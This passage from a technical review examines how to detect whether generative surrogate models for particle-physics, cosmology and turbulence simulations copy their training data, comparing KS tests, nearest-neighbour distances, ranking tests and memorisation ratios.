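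To show the best achievable result, the organisers also compared Geant4 showers with each other. For the classifiers, this baseline was the score of the Geant4 training showers against the Geant4 test showers, which is the same score a surrogate would get by returning its training file. On photon showers, the best submission, CaloDiffusion, was clearly worse than the Geant4 baseline in both the FPD and the AUC. A program that copied the training showers would therefore have beaten every submission on both measures.

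Recall could have exposed a program that replayed its training showers many times. To compute it, one draws a sphere around each generated shower, reaching to its fifth-nearest generated neighbour, and counts the held-out showers that fall inside any sphere. If every training shower appears dozens of times in the generated set, the nearest neighbours of each are identical copies, so the spheres shrink to points and recall falls to zero. But sets as small as the challenge's contain few such repeats, and a little noise on each copy would weaken the effect.

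Practice in 2026 is similar. *Just CaloCHILL* (Day-Hall, Gaede and colleagues, 2026) presents a surrogate for pion showers in a proposed detector. It compares 14 observables using the Wasserstein distance (how far the entries of one distribution must move to match the other) and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is more sensitive to shape. It also trains a classifier on eight features of each shower. The average Wasserstein distance for the best version of the surrogate was 2.7% of an observable's standard deviation, compared with 0.3% between two separate sets of Geant4 showers. Again, a replaying surrogate would score about 0.3%. The paper reports no test for copying. Two other 2026 papers on shower surrogates, *CaloArt* and *CaloTrilogy*, use much the same metrics as the challenge.

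The omission may do little harm for these surrogates, because copying starts later in training when the training set is larger. CaloCHILL's first stage, for example, was trained on 1.8 million showers. Relying on the same checks is much riskier with the small training sets used in cosmology and turbulence.

### Replaying 100,000 events ten million times

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test allows an exact calculation of how well replay can hide. It is a two-sample test for one observable. At each value of the observable, one compares the shares of the two samples that lie below it, and the KS distance is the largest difference. For samples of n and m events from the same distribution, Diefenbacher and colleagues give the expected distance as

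√(π/2) · ln 2 · √((n + m)/(nm))

They also apply this formula to a classifier's output to estimate how many simulator events a surrogate is worth.

Suppose a surrogate has memorised 100,000 training events and produces ten million events by replaying them at random. A physicist compares the result with 100,000 held-out events. For ten million independent events from the true distribution, the formula gives an expected distance of 0.0028 (n = 10,000,000 and m = 100,000). The replayed events contain only as much information as the 100,000 originals, so their expected distance is about 0.0039, the same as for two independent samples of 100,000.

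The difference is too small for the test to detect reliably. An independent sample from the simulator would show a distance of 0.0039 or more about one time in ten, so the p-value is about 0.10, and most physicists would accept the surrogate. Because the distance varies by chance, the test would reject the replayed sample only about 31% of the time at the usual threshold of p = 0.05.

| Ten million events from | 100,000 held-out events | 10 million held-out events | The 100,000 training events |
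|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect surrogate | 0.0028 | 0.0004 | 0.0028 |
| A surrogate that replays | 0.0039 | 0.0028 | 0.0003 |

*Expected KS distance from three different reference samples.*

The replayed sample would clearly fail a comparison with ten million held-out events, because that many events would reveal the chance differences between the 100,000 events it copies and the true distribution. However, having that many held-out events would make the surrogate redundant.

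Even a failed test would not indicate copying, because a surrogate that shifts a bell-shaped observable by 1% of its standard deviation also has a KS distance of about 0.004. As Diefenbacher and colleagues note, any test will reject any surrogate if the sample is large enough. Physicists therefore judge a surrogate by the size of the discrepancy, which is very small for one that replays its training data.

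### When the reference is the training set

If the physicist compares the surrogate with its own training set, as in the last column of the table, the replayed events are about ten times closer to the reference than an independent sample would be. Every check in this section has the same problem. With the training set as reference, exact replay brings the FPD close to zero, and even a perfect classifier can only guess.

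An independent sample of ten million would practically never have a KS distance as small as 0.0003, so a distance that small is strong evidence of copying. But physicists normally use the KS test to detect only distances that are too large, and used that way it would give the replayed sample a p-value of almost 1.

Das and colleagues point out that comparing a surrogate's events with the training events can still reveal missing features, blurred peaks and thin tails. But using this comparison to rank surrogates or to decide when to stop training is a mistake, because the best score goes to the version that follows the training set's chance fluctuations most closely. It is the same mistake as choosing the bandwidth of a kernel density estimate by its fit to the training events.

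Developers commonly choose which saved version of a network to keep by how well its output matches the simulation. Two GAN teams in the CaloChallenge, CaloShowerGAN and BoloGAN, saved their networks about a thousand times during training and kept the version whose total-energy histogram best matched Geant4. Whether this favours copying depends on which Geant4 showers are used as the reference.

### How to hold out events

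A held-out event must be independent of every training event. Geant4 simulates each shower separately, so a random split of the showers is enough. In cosmology and turbulence, one simulation often supplies many training events, and a random split then puts close relatives on both sides:

- Neighbouring slices through a simulated cube cut through the same clumps and filaments of matter.
- Successive time steps of a turbulent flow contain the same eddies, slightly displaced.
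- Rotated, mirrored or shifted copies of a map, which researchers often add to enlarge a training set, contain the same structures as the original.

If events related to the training events end up in the held-out set, a surrogate that copies its training data will seem to predict held-out events well. Its held-out loss may keep falling after copying has begun, so early stopping comes too late. Tests for copying also become less reliable, because the held-out events are themselves unusually close to the training set.

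The solution is to assign each whole simulation to either the training set or the held-out set before slicing it, extracting time steps or making augmented copies. Runs that start from the same initial conditions, such as a hydrodynamical CAMELS run and its matched N-body run, belong in the same set. If there is only one long turbulence run, the next best choice is to leave a gap between the training and held-out periods that is longer than the flow takes to decorrelate from its earlier state.

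A proper split holds out whole simulations, which can leave few independent samples for testing. For the surrogate trained on 100,000 patches from 64 simulations, a tenth of the data would be about six simulations. These would contain roughly 10,000 patches, but patches from the same simulation are not independent. Formulas like the one for the KS distance assume independent events, so using 10,000 as the sample size would make the test look far more precise than it is.

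The held-out events must also come from the same version of the simulator as the training events. The CaloChallenge's training and test files for pion showers came from slightly different versions of the ATLAS software, and Krause and colleagues found that a classifier could separate the two Geant4 samples better than chance. Even a perfect surrogate for the training version would therefore have scored worse than the ideal 0.5.

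Finally, nobody should use the held-out set to choose the model. That requires one set for training, a second for deciding when to stop and which version to keep, and a third for the final check. The CaloChallenge supplied separate training and evaluation files, but the teams ran their own checks on the same evaluation file that the organisers used for the final scores.

The CaloCHILL project blurs these roles further. Day-Hall and colleagues compared the larger versions of its main generator with Geant4 at four points in training and kept the closest, as measured by the same two distances they then reported as results. This choice probably biases the scores only a little, and the origin of the reference showers matters more. The researchers held out 50,000 showers when training the surrogate's first stage, but their main comparison uses 100,000 Geant4 showers, and they do not say where these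 came from. Unless these came from a separate run, at least half of them were also used to train that stage.

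## What does the distance to the nearest training event show?

A surrogate that copies its training set generates events unusually close to training events. A nearest-neighbour check measures this closeness, and can provide strong evidence of copying if the distance metric suits the events and there are real events for comparison. It cannot show that a surrogate generalises, because unrealistic events are also far from the training set.

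### The steps of the check

1. Choose a representation of the events and a measure of distance. The simplest choice is to list the value in every cell or pixel and use the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences.
2. For each generated event, find the closest training event and record the distance.
3. Do the same for held-out events. Their distances to the training set are the baseline.
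4. Compare the two sets of distances, by eye or with a formal test. An excess of small distances among the generated events indicates copying.

The distance to the nearest training event is meaningful only when compared with a baseline. In the earlier example with ten training values, a surrogate's average distance of 0.14 was acceptable only because fresh simulator events averaged 0.13.

If there are no events to spare for a held-out set, the usual substitute is a training-to-training baseline, which is the distance from each training event to the nearest other training event. The two baselines nearly agree for a large set of independent events but can differ a lot for a small one. The ten training values happen to be spread unusually evenly, so they lie 0.36 from their nearest neighbours on average, almost three times the figure for fresh events. Even the good surrogate would seem to copy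 if it were compared with that baseline.

Related training events can cause the opposite error, making real copying look normal. Successive time steps of a flow, for example, lie close together, which lowers the training-to-training distances used as the baseline. The search for each training event's nearest neighbour should therefore skip all events from the same simulation, or those from nearby times if there is only one long run.

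### CaloGAN and the trouble with pictures

CaloGAN is an early example of the nearest-neighbour check in physics. It was trained on 100,000 showers each for photons, positrons and charged pions. The full paper by Paganini and colleagues shows five randomly selected training showers of each type next to the nearest generated showers by Euclidean distance. *Accelerating Science with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Paganini, de Oliveira and Nachman, 2017), a short letter on the same surrogate, reported "no evidence of memorization" because the closest images "do not look exactly the same".

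This is weak evidence, because a slightly altered copy would not look exactly the same either. Without a baseline, the reader also cannot judge how similar two independent showers would look.

Five pairs are also far too few to detect rare copying. If 1% of a surrogate's output consists of copies, five random generated events include no copy 95% of the time. About 300 events are needed for a 95% chance of including one. Van den Burg and Williams make the same objection to small selections of pairs. They also found that some sample images in several published papers on generative models were very similar to training images.

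The direction of the search matters too. Suppose a surrogate only replays its 100,000 training showers at random, and we generate 20,000 showers. Each training shower has an 18% chance of appearing among them. If we pick five training showers and look for their nearest generated neighbours, there is a 37% chance that none of the five has been replayed and we miss the copying. Starting from the generated showers would reveal it, because every one of them has an exact match in the training set.

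In her doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning Solutions for High Energy Physics*, Paganini (2019) replaced the pictures with histograms of nearest-neighbour distances. For each particle type, she took 20,000 Geant4 showers and 20,000 generated ones and measured these distances within each set and between the sets, in both directions. For photons and positrons, a Geant4 shower was about as far from its nearest generated neighbour as from its nearest Geant4 neighbour. Distances within the generated set were also similar to those within the Geant4 set.

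These histograms include the baseline that the pictures lack. However, Paganini does not specify, when describing the comparison, whether the 20,000 Geant4 showers came from the training set. If they did not, the distances could not reveal copying. If they were a random fifth of the training set, the search would have excluded the originals of four in five copies.

The distances within the generated set are better evidence of whether CaloGAN copied its training showers. If it had replayed its training set at random, about 18% of the 20,000 generated showers would have had an exact duplicate among the others, and the histogram would have had a large spike at zero. CaloGAN therefore probably did not just replay its training set, but copying in 1% of its output could easily have gone unnoticed in the histograms.

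Searching from the training events can help identify which events a surrogate has copied, although it is better at detecting widespread copying. Van den Burg and Williams tried this with a VAE trained on 162,770 photographs of faces. For each training image, they divided the distance to the nearest validation image by the distance to the nearest generated image, using equal numbers of validation and generated images. A ratio above 1 suggests copying. The ratios did not correlate strongly with a separate score of how much the model's density at an image depended on having trained on it. A single ratio is noisy because it depends on which images the model happened to generate.

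### Cosine similarity in turbulence

For turbulence, Biferale and Buzzicotti recommend the maximum cosine similarity. It treats the generated event x and each training event x_i as long lists of numbers and measures the angle between them:

S_max(x) = max_i (x · x_i) / (|x| |x_i|)

The similarity is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other and 0 if the two are perpendicular. The baseline comes from repeatedly taking one training event and finding its greatest similarity to any other training event.

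Biferale and Buzzicotti describe how the distribution of S_max should change during training. At first the model generates noise, and the similarities are close to zero. As it learns to generalise, their distribution approaches the baseline. If training continues for too long, the values cluster near 1.

If two events are rescaled to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance between them is 2(1 − S), where S is their cosine similarity. This rescaling works well for turbulent velocities, which average to zero, but badly for maps of matter density, where every pixel is positive. Two independent maps with mean 1 and fluctuations of standard deviation 0.3 have a cosine similarity of about 0.92 only because they share a mean. Subtracting the mean first reduces the similarity to about zero.

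As an application, the perspective cites work on Lagrangian turbulence, which follows individual particles carried by a flow. In the 2025 version of that work, *Deterministic diffusion models for Lagrangian turbulence*, Li, Tuteri and colleagues trained two diffusion models with different architectures on the same 327,680 simulated trajectories. They gave both models identical random numbers and compared the generated trajectories with each other, rather than with the training set. Most pairs had a cosine similarity close to 1. *Physics-Constrained Diffusion Model for Synthesis of 3D Turbulent Data* (Li, Buzzicotti and colleagues, 2026) similarly compares two versions of a model trained on 600 snapshots of a rotating flow, and also finds high similarity.

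Such agreement between two models shows that the output depends little on the details of the network. It is not evidence against copying, because two models that had both reached the exact solution of the denoising task would return the same training event from the same noise. Favero and colleagues avoided this problem in their earlier experiment by training the two models on separate sets of faces.

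### Thresholds and false alarms

Counting copies requires a similarity cut-off. One option is the 95th percentile of training-to-training similarity, which 5% of the training events exceed by definition. A perfect surrogate generates events from the same distribution, so about 5% of its output also exceeds the cut-off, and only a larger share suggests copying.

If a share c of the output consists of copies and the rest behaves like real events, the share above the cut is

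0.05 + 0.95 c

If 7% of a surrogate's events were above the cut, about 2% of all its events would therefore be copies. About 70% of the events above the cut would be ordinary, so an event's being above it does not prove that the event is a copy.

The cut is uncertain when the training set is small. With 600 snapshots, the 95th percentile depends on the 30 highest similarities, and 4% or 6% of a perfect surrogate's samples could easily exceed it instead of the expected 5%. A stricter cut, such as the 99.9th percentile, gives fewer false alarms but needs thousands of baseline events to estimate.

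The one-third rule that Bonnaire and colleagues applied to generated faces needs no baseline, because it compares the distances to the nearest and second-nearest training images. If the training events are spread evenly around a generated event in d dimensions, the chance of a false alarm is (1/3)^d, which is one in three for d = 1 and about 3 in 10 billion for d = 20. However, the rule misses a copy of any event that appears twice in the training set, because the two nearest neighbours are then equally close. The same problem arises when the training set includes time steps that barely differ.

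### Why more events hardly shorten the distances

One might expect a large training set to fill the space of events so densely that every new event lands next to an old one. In many dimensions this does not happen. Suppose the density of events around some point is p. A ball of radius r around that point contains about

n_train × p × c_d × r^d

training events, where c_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The nearest training event lies roughly where this number reaches one, so its distance is proportional to n_train^(−1/d).

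| Independent dimensions d | Shortening from ten times more events | Events needed to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2 times as many |
| 2 | 68% | 4 times as many |
| 5 | 37% | 32 times as many |
| 20 | 11% | about a million times as many |
| 100 | 2% | about 10^30 times as many |

As before, d counts independent dimensions, not cells or pixels.

When events have many independent dimensions, exact copies are easy to recognise because they lie at distance zero from a training event, while new real events lie well away from all of them, even when the training set is huge. Partial copies are much harder to find because the nearest training event is not much closer than a random one. For example, if events are Gaussian with 100 independent dimensions, each with standard deviation 1, two random events lie about 14 apart, and the nearest of 100,000 training events is still about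 10.5 away. A generated event that copies a quarter of its values exactly from one training event lies about 12 from that event, so a nearest-neighbour search would usually return a different training event and miss the copying.

### Shifts, particle lists and sparse showers

Euclidean distance compares cells one by one, so it can miss a shifted copy of a training image. Van den Burg and Williams note that a shift of a few pixels is enough. If a map has one bright pixel of value 1 on an empty background, a copy shifted by one pixel is √2 away from the original, while an empty map is only 1 away.

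In a realistic map, shifts hide copied fine detail first. Moving a wave pattern by a quarter of its wavelength makes it uncorrelated with the original. A shift of two pixels therefore hides copied detail with a wavelength of eight pixels, but hardly affects structures that span the whole map.

This matters in cosmology because the universe has no preferred position or direction, so a shifted or rotated copy of a map is as plausible as the original. One remedy is to try every shift and rotation and keep the smallest distance. A 128-by-128 map with periodic edges has 16,384 shifts in each of eight orientations (four rotations, with and without mirroring), or 131,072 combinations. A Fourier transform can compare all the shifts at once. The baseline must be computed with the same search, because the smallest of 131,072 distances is shorter than a typical one even for independent maps.

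Researchers also shrink or crop images before the search, or compare features that a separate network computes from them. A power spectrum also ignores shifts, but it discards so much information that two independent maps can have nearly the same one. Comparing power spectra would therefore wrongly flag some independent maps as copies.

A collision event is often a list of particles in an arbitrary order. If one list gives the particle energies as 50 and 10 GeV and another as 10 and 50 GeV, their Euclidean distance is 57 GeV, although the two events may be identical. Sorting the particles by energy solves this case. But if two particles have nearly equal energies and very different directions, a tiny change in energy can swap them in the sorted list and make the distance large. It is safer to pair the particles of the two events so that the total difference is as small as possible. This takes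 much more computing time, since the best pairing has to be found for every generated event with every training event.

Some charged pions produce sparse showers, which deposit energy in only a handful of calorimeter cells. Paganini found that sparse Geant4 showers lie very close to their nearest neighbours because they vary so little. A distance threshold suited to dense showers would wrongly count many of them as copies.

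CaloGAN generated too few of these sparse showers, so it had fewer small distances for a reason unrelated to copying. In a histogram of all showers, a shortage like this can cancel an excess of small distances caused by copying among other showers. It is safer to compare generated and held-out showers with similar numbers of active cells.

### Energy, scale and partial copies

A difference in total energy can dominate the Euclidean distance between two showers. If the length of a 50 GeV training shower is defined as the square root of its summed squared cell energies, a copy with every cell scaled up by 20% is 0.2 lengths away. A different 50 GeV shower with the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the first is only 0.14 lengths away, so a Euclidean search would rank it as closer than the scaled copy. Dividing every shower by its total energy first, or using cosine similarity, removes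 this effect.

Large structures can dominate the distance in the same way. Biferale and Buzzicotti warn that Euclidean distance between turbulent flows depends mainly on the scales that contain most of the energy, and barely reflects the small-scale fluctuations that make turbulence difficult to model. In an idealised flow, the energy at wavenumber k (the inverse of the length scale) falls as k^(−5/3). Structures more than 30 times smaller than the largest then hold about 10% of the energy. If a surrogate copied all of these small structures exactly but generated new large ones, its distance to the training event would fall by only about 5%.

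The rotating flow studied by Li and colleagues shows how strong this effect is. They split each velocity field into its average along the rotation axis, which contains the large vortex columns, and the remaining three-dimensional fluctuations. A standard diffusion model they used for comparison got the fluctuations wrong, but the cosine similarity of the averaged part was still close to 1. To measure agreement at small scales, they had to calculate the similarity from the fluctuations alone. A check for copying can similarly separate the events into ranges of scale and repeat the search in each range. Biferale and Buzzicotti caution that the result may be good for some quantities and poor for others, especially at small scales.

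A surrogate may also copy only one region of an event. Hunt and colleagues showed that a network that works on local patches can combine patches from different training images. A generated map with four quarters, each copied from a different training map, is clearly unlike any single training map as a whole, but searching for the nearest match to each patch would find the copies. The baseline must then also come from patches, because small patches contain fewer independent values and resemble each other more often by chance.

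### Surrogates that take an input

If a surrogate takes an energy or a set of physical parameters as input, the generated and baseline events should have the same inputs. Euclidean distances between showers grow with energy, roughly in proportion if the shape stays the same. The average distance for showers spread evenly between 1 and 100 GeV would then be about five times the average at 10 GeV. A perfect set of generated 10 GeV showers would appear to contain many copies of training events if it were compared with that baseline.

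A proper baseline is easy to obtain for CaloGAN. Its training set contains about 2,000 showers of each type within 1 GeV of any energy well inside the range, and Geant4 can produce new showers at exactly the required energy. In cosmology, a training set may contain only one simulation for each combination of parameters, so a proper baseline requires new simulations with those parameters, which take a lot of compute. A baseline that uses held-out simulations with similar parameters takes less compute, but it mixes the effect of copying with the effect of changing the parameters.

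The distance check should cover inputs from the training set as well as new ones, because a surrogate might copy a training event only when given that event's own input.

### Why a large distance proves little

Random noise is far from every training event, so it would pass any test that flags only similarities that are too high. Each trajectory in the Lagrangian study consists of 6,000 numbers, three velocity components at 2,000 times. The greatest cosine similarity between pure noise and any of the 327,680 trajectories would be at most about 0.07. Comparing the whole distribution with the baseline reveals the noise, because its similarities are far too low. The oversmoothed surrogate in the ten-value example can be detected in the same way.

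A surrogate can match the baseline distances and still fail to generalise. The false clusters described earlier can go unnoticed if they lie at ordinary distances from the training set, and slight errors in the shape of a distribution can leave the nearest-neighbour distances almost unchanged. Histograms and classifiers are still needed to find such errors, even though replayed events can pass those tests.

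## Which statistical tests turn distances into evidence of copying?

The clearest evidence comes from tests that compare generated events with held-out events. Twenty held-out events can be enough to show that a surrogate only reproduces its training set, but detecting copies that make up 1% of its output can take tens of thousands. Several tests need no held-out events, but most of them can wrongly flag an accurate surrogate as copying.

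### Nearest-neighbour accuracy

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, proposed judging a generative model by how well a classifier can tell its output from real data. If the two samples come from the same distribution, the classifier's accuracy on n held-out events is about 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or 1.1 percentage points for 2,000 events. One of their classifiers labels each event by a vote among its nearest neighbours.

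Xu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks*, used a version with only one neighbour. It pools equal numbers of real and generated events, then labels each one real or generated to match its nearest neighbour in the pool. If the distributions match, the neighbour is equally likely to be real or generated, so the accuracy is about 50%. If the generated events are unrealistic, most events have a neighbour of their own kind and the accuracy rises towards 100%.

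Copying lowers the accuracy. If the real events are the training set and the surrogate has produced one exact copy of each, every event's nearest neighbour is its duplicate, which is of the other kind, so the accuracy is 0%. An accuracy well below 50% against the training set is therefore a sign of copying.

However, the effects of copying and poor fit can cancel out. Suppose half of a surrogate's events are copies and the other half are unrealistic events that lie close together. The test misclassifies all the copies but correctly classifies all the unrealistic events, so its accuracy on the generated events is 50%, the same as expected for a perfect surrogate.

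Xu and colleagues report the accuracy on real and generated events separately, which helps to reveal mode collapse but not this cancellation. They also repeat the test with held-out events in place of the training events, and comparing the two results does reveal the cancellation. Poor fit raises the accuracy in both versions, while copying lowers it only against the training set. In the example, the accuracy on generated events would be about 67% against the held-out set, 17 points higher than against the training set. Xu and colleagues applied this comparison to two types of GAN and found overfitting only when there were very few training images.

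The test also works badly when the generated sample is smaller than the training set, because the two samples in the pool must be the same size. Suppose a surrogate replays 100,000 training events at random, and we compare 10,000 of its events with 10,000 of the training events. Nine out of ten copies then have no original in the pool, and the accuracy is about 48%, although every generated event is a copy. Meehan and colleagues observed this with kernel density estimates of handwritten digits. They used 10,000 of the 50,000 training images, and the estimates that copied most had accuracies closest to 50%.

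### Ranking the distances

Meehan and colleagues designed their own test to avoid this problem. It searches the whole training set for the nearest neighbour of each generated event, and uses held-out events as the baseline:

1. Measure the distance to the nearest training event for each of m generated events and n held-out events.
2. Compare every generated event with every held-out event, and let U be the number of pairs in which the generated event is farther from the training set. (Sorting all the distances gives the same number faster: U is the sum of the generated events' ranks minus m(m+1)/2.)
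3. Standardise the result:

Z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12)

This is the Mann–Whitney test, a standard way to check whether values in one sample tend to be larger than those in another. For a perfect surrogate, Z has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A strongly negative Z suggests copying, and a strongly positive one suggests underfitting.

If 1,000 generated events are compared with 1,000 held-out events, and the generated event is closer to the training set in 60% of the million pairs, then U is 400,000. A perfect surrogate would average 500,000 with a standard deviation of 12,913, so Z = −7.7, which a perfect surrogate would practically never produce. A surrogate would give this result if a fifth of its events were exact copies and the rest were like fresh simulator events.

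Z depends on both the sample size and the amount of copying. The same 60% gives Z = −2.4 with 100 events on each side and −24.5 with 10,000. The share of pairs is therefore better for comparing surrogates, while Z shows whether the difference from 50% could be due to chance.

A surrogate may copy in one region and underfit in another, so Meehan and colleagues also divide the space of events into cells by clustering the training events with the k-means algorithm. They calculate Z within each cell and average the values, weighting each cell by its share of the held-out events, to get a statistic they call C_T. Each cell should contain at least 20 generated and 20 held-out events.

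Averaging over cells makes C_T vary less than a single Z, so C_T is not a standardised score. With 16 equally large cells, C_T for a perfect surrogate has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a value of −2 is as unusual as a single Z of −8.

### How the ranking test performed

Meehan and colleagues first tried the test on a two-dimensional dataset of two interlocking half-moons. They used 2,000 training points, 1,000 held-out points and 1,000 points drawn from a kernel density estimate, whose bandwidth they varied from 0.001 to 10. Held-out likelihood was best at a bandwidth of about 0.13. C_T was close to zero near that bandwidth and fell sharply at smaller ones. The Fréchet distance and a precision-and-recall measure hardly changed below the best bandwidth, so they did not detect the copying. Nearest-neighbour accuracy fell only slightly.

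Handwritten digits were a harder case. With 10,000 held-out images, C_T again separated estimates that copied from those that were too smooth, but it also indicated slight copying in the estimate with the best likelihood. Across 20 VAEs, C_T was negative for the larger models and positive for the smaller ones. Within one VAE, Z was −8.5 in one region and +3.3 in another, so a single test over all regions could have missed some of the copying.

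They also tested BigGAN, a large image generator, on three types of image, including coffee and soap bubbles. C_T was below zero at nearly all settings, but this is weaker evidence of copying. There were only 50 held-out images of each type, which allowed three cells, and the copying cells shown in the paper scored only −1.5 and −1.0. Most of the settings also restricted the generator to more typical images, which can shorten the distances without copying.

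### When narrow output looks like copying

If a surrogate's events vary too little, they lie closer to the centre of the distribution and therefore closer to training events in general. The ranking test can then give a false positive for copying, and the risk grows with the number of dimensions. Suppose events are Gaussian with 100 independent dimensions and the training set has 100,000 events. If the surrogate's spread is about 3% too small in every dimension, its events would be closer to the training set in roughly 60% of pairs, the result that gave Z = −7.7 above. Dividing the space into cells would not reliably prevent this.

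Comparing distances to the training set with distances to a held-out set can distinguish copying from narrow output, because narrow output is closer to both sets, while copies are closer only to the training set. *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging* (2026) applies this comparison to two diffusion models of brain-scan measurements, checking whether the nearest real sample to each generated one is in the training set or the held-out set. Once the two sets were matched in size and in the subjects' characteristics, the training set was nearer for 49.8% of samples from one model and 50.0% from the other, as expected without copying.

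The training and held-out sets can differ in size if the expected share takes their sizes into account. With 100,000 training events and 1,000 held-out events, the nearest event to a perfect surrogate's output is a held-out one about 1% of the time. In 10,000 generated events, that would be about 100 cases, compared with none for a surrogate that replays its training set.

### Rare copies

Suppose a share c of a surrogate's output consists of exact copies and the rest is like fresh simulator events. With n generated and n held-out events, the ranking test gives on average

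Z ≈ −c √(1.5 n)

If every generated event is a copy, 20 generated and 20 held-out events are enough to give Z = −5.4. But if only 1% are copies, 1,000 of each give Z = −0.4, and reaching −3 takes 60,000 of each. Even with unlimited output from the surrogate, the test would still need 30,000 held-out events to reach −3.

Rare copies are easier to detect from the smallest distances. In a sample of 1,000 generated events, 1% copying means about ten copies. If these are closer to the training set than any of 1,000 held-out events, the ten smallest distances all belong to generated events. For a perfect surrogate, the chance of this is about one in a thousand. The number of distances to examine has to be fixed in advance, since one could otherwise choose the number that gives the most striking result. This method only detects close copies, and would still miss copies of a single region or of the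 fine detail.

### Counting events around each training event

Bhattacharjee and colleagues test for copying around each training event separately. In their definition, given earlier, a ball around a training event counts as copied if the surrogate puts at least λ times as much probability into it as the simulator does, and the simulator's share is no more than γ. Their algorithm estimates the copy rate in three steps:

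1. Generate a large sample from the surrogate.
2. Around each training event, find the largest ball that meets the two conditions.
3. Generate a fresh sample and report the share of it that falls inside any of these balls.

The algorithm needs no held-out events, but it has to estimate what share of the simulator's events falls in each ball, and most of the balls are too small to contain a second training event. It therefore extrapolates from the number of training events in a larger ball with the same centre, assuming that the share shrinks as r^k, where r is the radius and k is the number of independent dimensions. For example, in two dimensions, if a ball holds 20% of the training events, one with a tenth of the radius should hold 0.2%.

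Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that, with enough training events, the estimate is close to the true copy rate with high probability, allowing for small changes in λ and γ. The number of events required depends on how small r must be for the r^k rule to hold. They also prove that no method can avoid this dependence, so no test is guaranteed to work on a distribution that may have unknown fine structure. Calorimeter showers may also violate the r^k rule because a sparse shower, with few active cells, has fewer independent dimensions than a dense one, so no single k fits both.

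They compared their method with the ranking test, again using the half-moons and 2,000 training points. Part of the generated output was slightly noisy copies of 20 training points, and they blurred the rest to hide the copies, as in the model described earlier. The table gives the median p-values over ten runs, where a small value is evidence of copying.

| Test | Perfect model | 10% copies | 20% copies | 30% copies | 40% copies |
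|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balls around training points | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Ranking test, 1 cell | 0.541 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.858 | 0.026 |
| Ranking test, 5 cells | 0.113 | 0.976 | 0.780 | 0.081 | 0.007 |
| Ranking test, 20 cells | 0.035 | 0.279 | 0.093 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

The ball method detected every level of copying, while the ranking test needed many cells or a large share of copies. But with 20 cells, the ranking test also gave a perfect model a p-value of 0.035, below the usual threshold of 0.05. This happened because Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported the lowest score in any cell instead of the average. The smallest of 20 independent p-values has a median of 0.034 even without copying. Multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of cells corrects for this and turns 0.035 into 0.70. It also turns the 0.005 for 30% copies into 0.10, so the corrected ranking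 test would detect only the highest level of copying.

The example favours the ball method because all the copies come from 1% of the training points, so each copied point stands out. If a surrogate spreads its copies evenly over the training set, the method needs a much larger generated sample to detect the excess around each event. Even this example used 200,000 generated points, 100 for every training point. The same ratio for 100,000 training showers would require ten million generated showers, which CaloGAN could produce in about two minutes on a graphics processor, although a diffusion model would take far longer. The method also cannot detect transformed copies, such as an image with a colour filter, because they lie far from the original.

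### Authenticity

Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, describe a model's output as a mixture of new samples and noisy copies:

p_gen = A × p_new + (1 − A) × p_copy

Here p_copy is the distribution obtained by picking a training event at random and adding Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation ε. The authenticity A is the share of the output that is new. It depends on ε, which sets how much noise still counts as copying. For example, every sample from a kernel density estimate is a training event plus noise, so its authenticity is zero if ε equals its bandwidth, even when the estimate matches the true distribution well.

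In practice, the authenticity score is the share of generated events that are not counted as copies. The usual rule counts a generated event as a copy if it is closer to its nearest training event than that training event is to any other training event.

This rule produces many false alarms. In the earlier example with ten training values, it would label 93% of fresh simulator events as copies, partly because those values are evenly spread. With a very large training set of independent events, it would still label two-thirds of fresh events as copies in one dimension, and this share falls only towards one-half as dimensions are added. A low authenticity score therefore does not show copying by itself. Computing the same score for held-out events provides a baseline, but then the method no longer reduces the amount of simulation needed.

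### A measure from insurance

Insurers use generative models to produce economic scenarios, such as possible changes in interest rates, and often have too little data to hold any out. Junike, Flaig and Werner (2023), in *Validation of machine learning based scenario generators*, developed a memorisation ratio for this situation. For each training event, they measure the distance R to the nearest other training event and draw a ball of radius ρ^(1/d) R around it, where d is the number of dimensions. This ball has a fraction ρ of the volume of a ball with radius R. The training event counts as memorised if any generated event falls inside the smaller ball, and the ratio is the share of training events memorised.

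Unlike authenticity, the ratio comes with a known baseline. If the model is perfect and both samples are large, it approaches

ρ / (ρ + α)

where α is the number of training events divided by the number of generated events. With equal numbers and ρ = 0.25, a perfect model should therefore score 0.20, and a clearly higher score indicates copying. A smaller ρ lowers the baseline, which makes rare close copies easier to see.

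The formula is less reliable when the data have many dimensions. In simulations by Junike and colleagues with 100 training and 100 generated events, all drawn from the same distribution, the average ratio was 0.200 for two correlated Gaussian variables but 0.275 for 20 uniform ones. An insurer relying on the formula could have mistaken the higher ratio for evidence of copying.

A larger error can arise when the events have fewer independent dimensions than recorded values. If 504-cell showers had only 20 independent dimensions, using d = 504 would make the balls almost as large as those with radius R. A perfect surrogate would then score about 0.49 instead of 0.20. Setting d to the number of independent dimensions would correct the error, if one can estimate that number.

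### Comparing the two nearest training events

Machine-learning researchers still often use the one-third rule that Bonnaire and colleagues applied to faces. It counts a generated sample as a copy if the distance to its nearest training event is less than one-third of the distance to its second-nearest. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) and *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) both apply this rule unchanged. *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) sets the limit at 55% instead, so its copy rate is not directly comparable with theirs. Some papers, such as *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026), apply the limit to squared distances. A one-third limit on squared distances is equivalent to a 58% limit on ordinary distances.

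The rule misses copies of duplicated training events, so *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions* removes near-duplicates from the training set before the search. It also warns that a low copy rate is no general guarantee against memorisation. For turbulence, removing near-duplicates would mean thinning out successive time steps until the remaining ones clearly differ.

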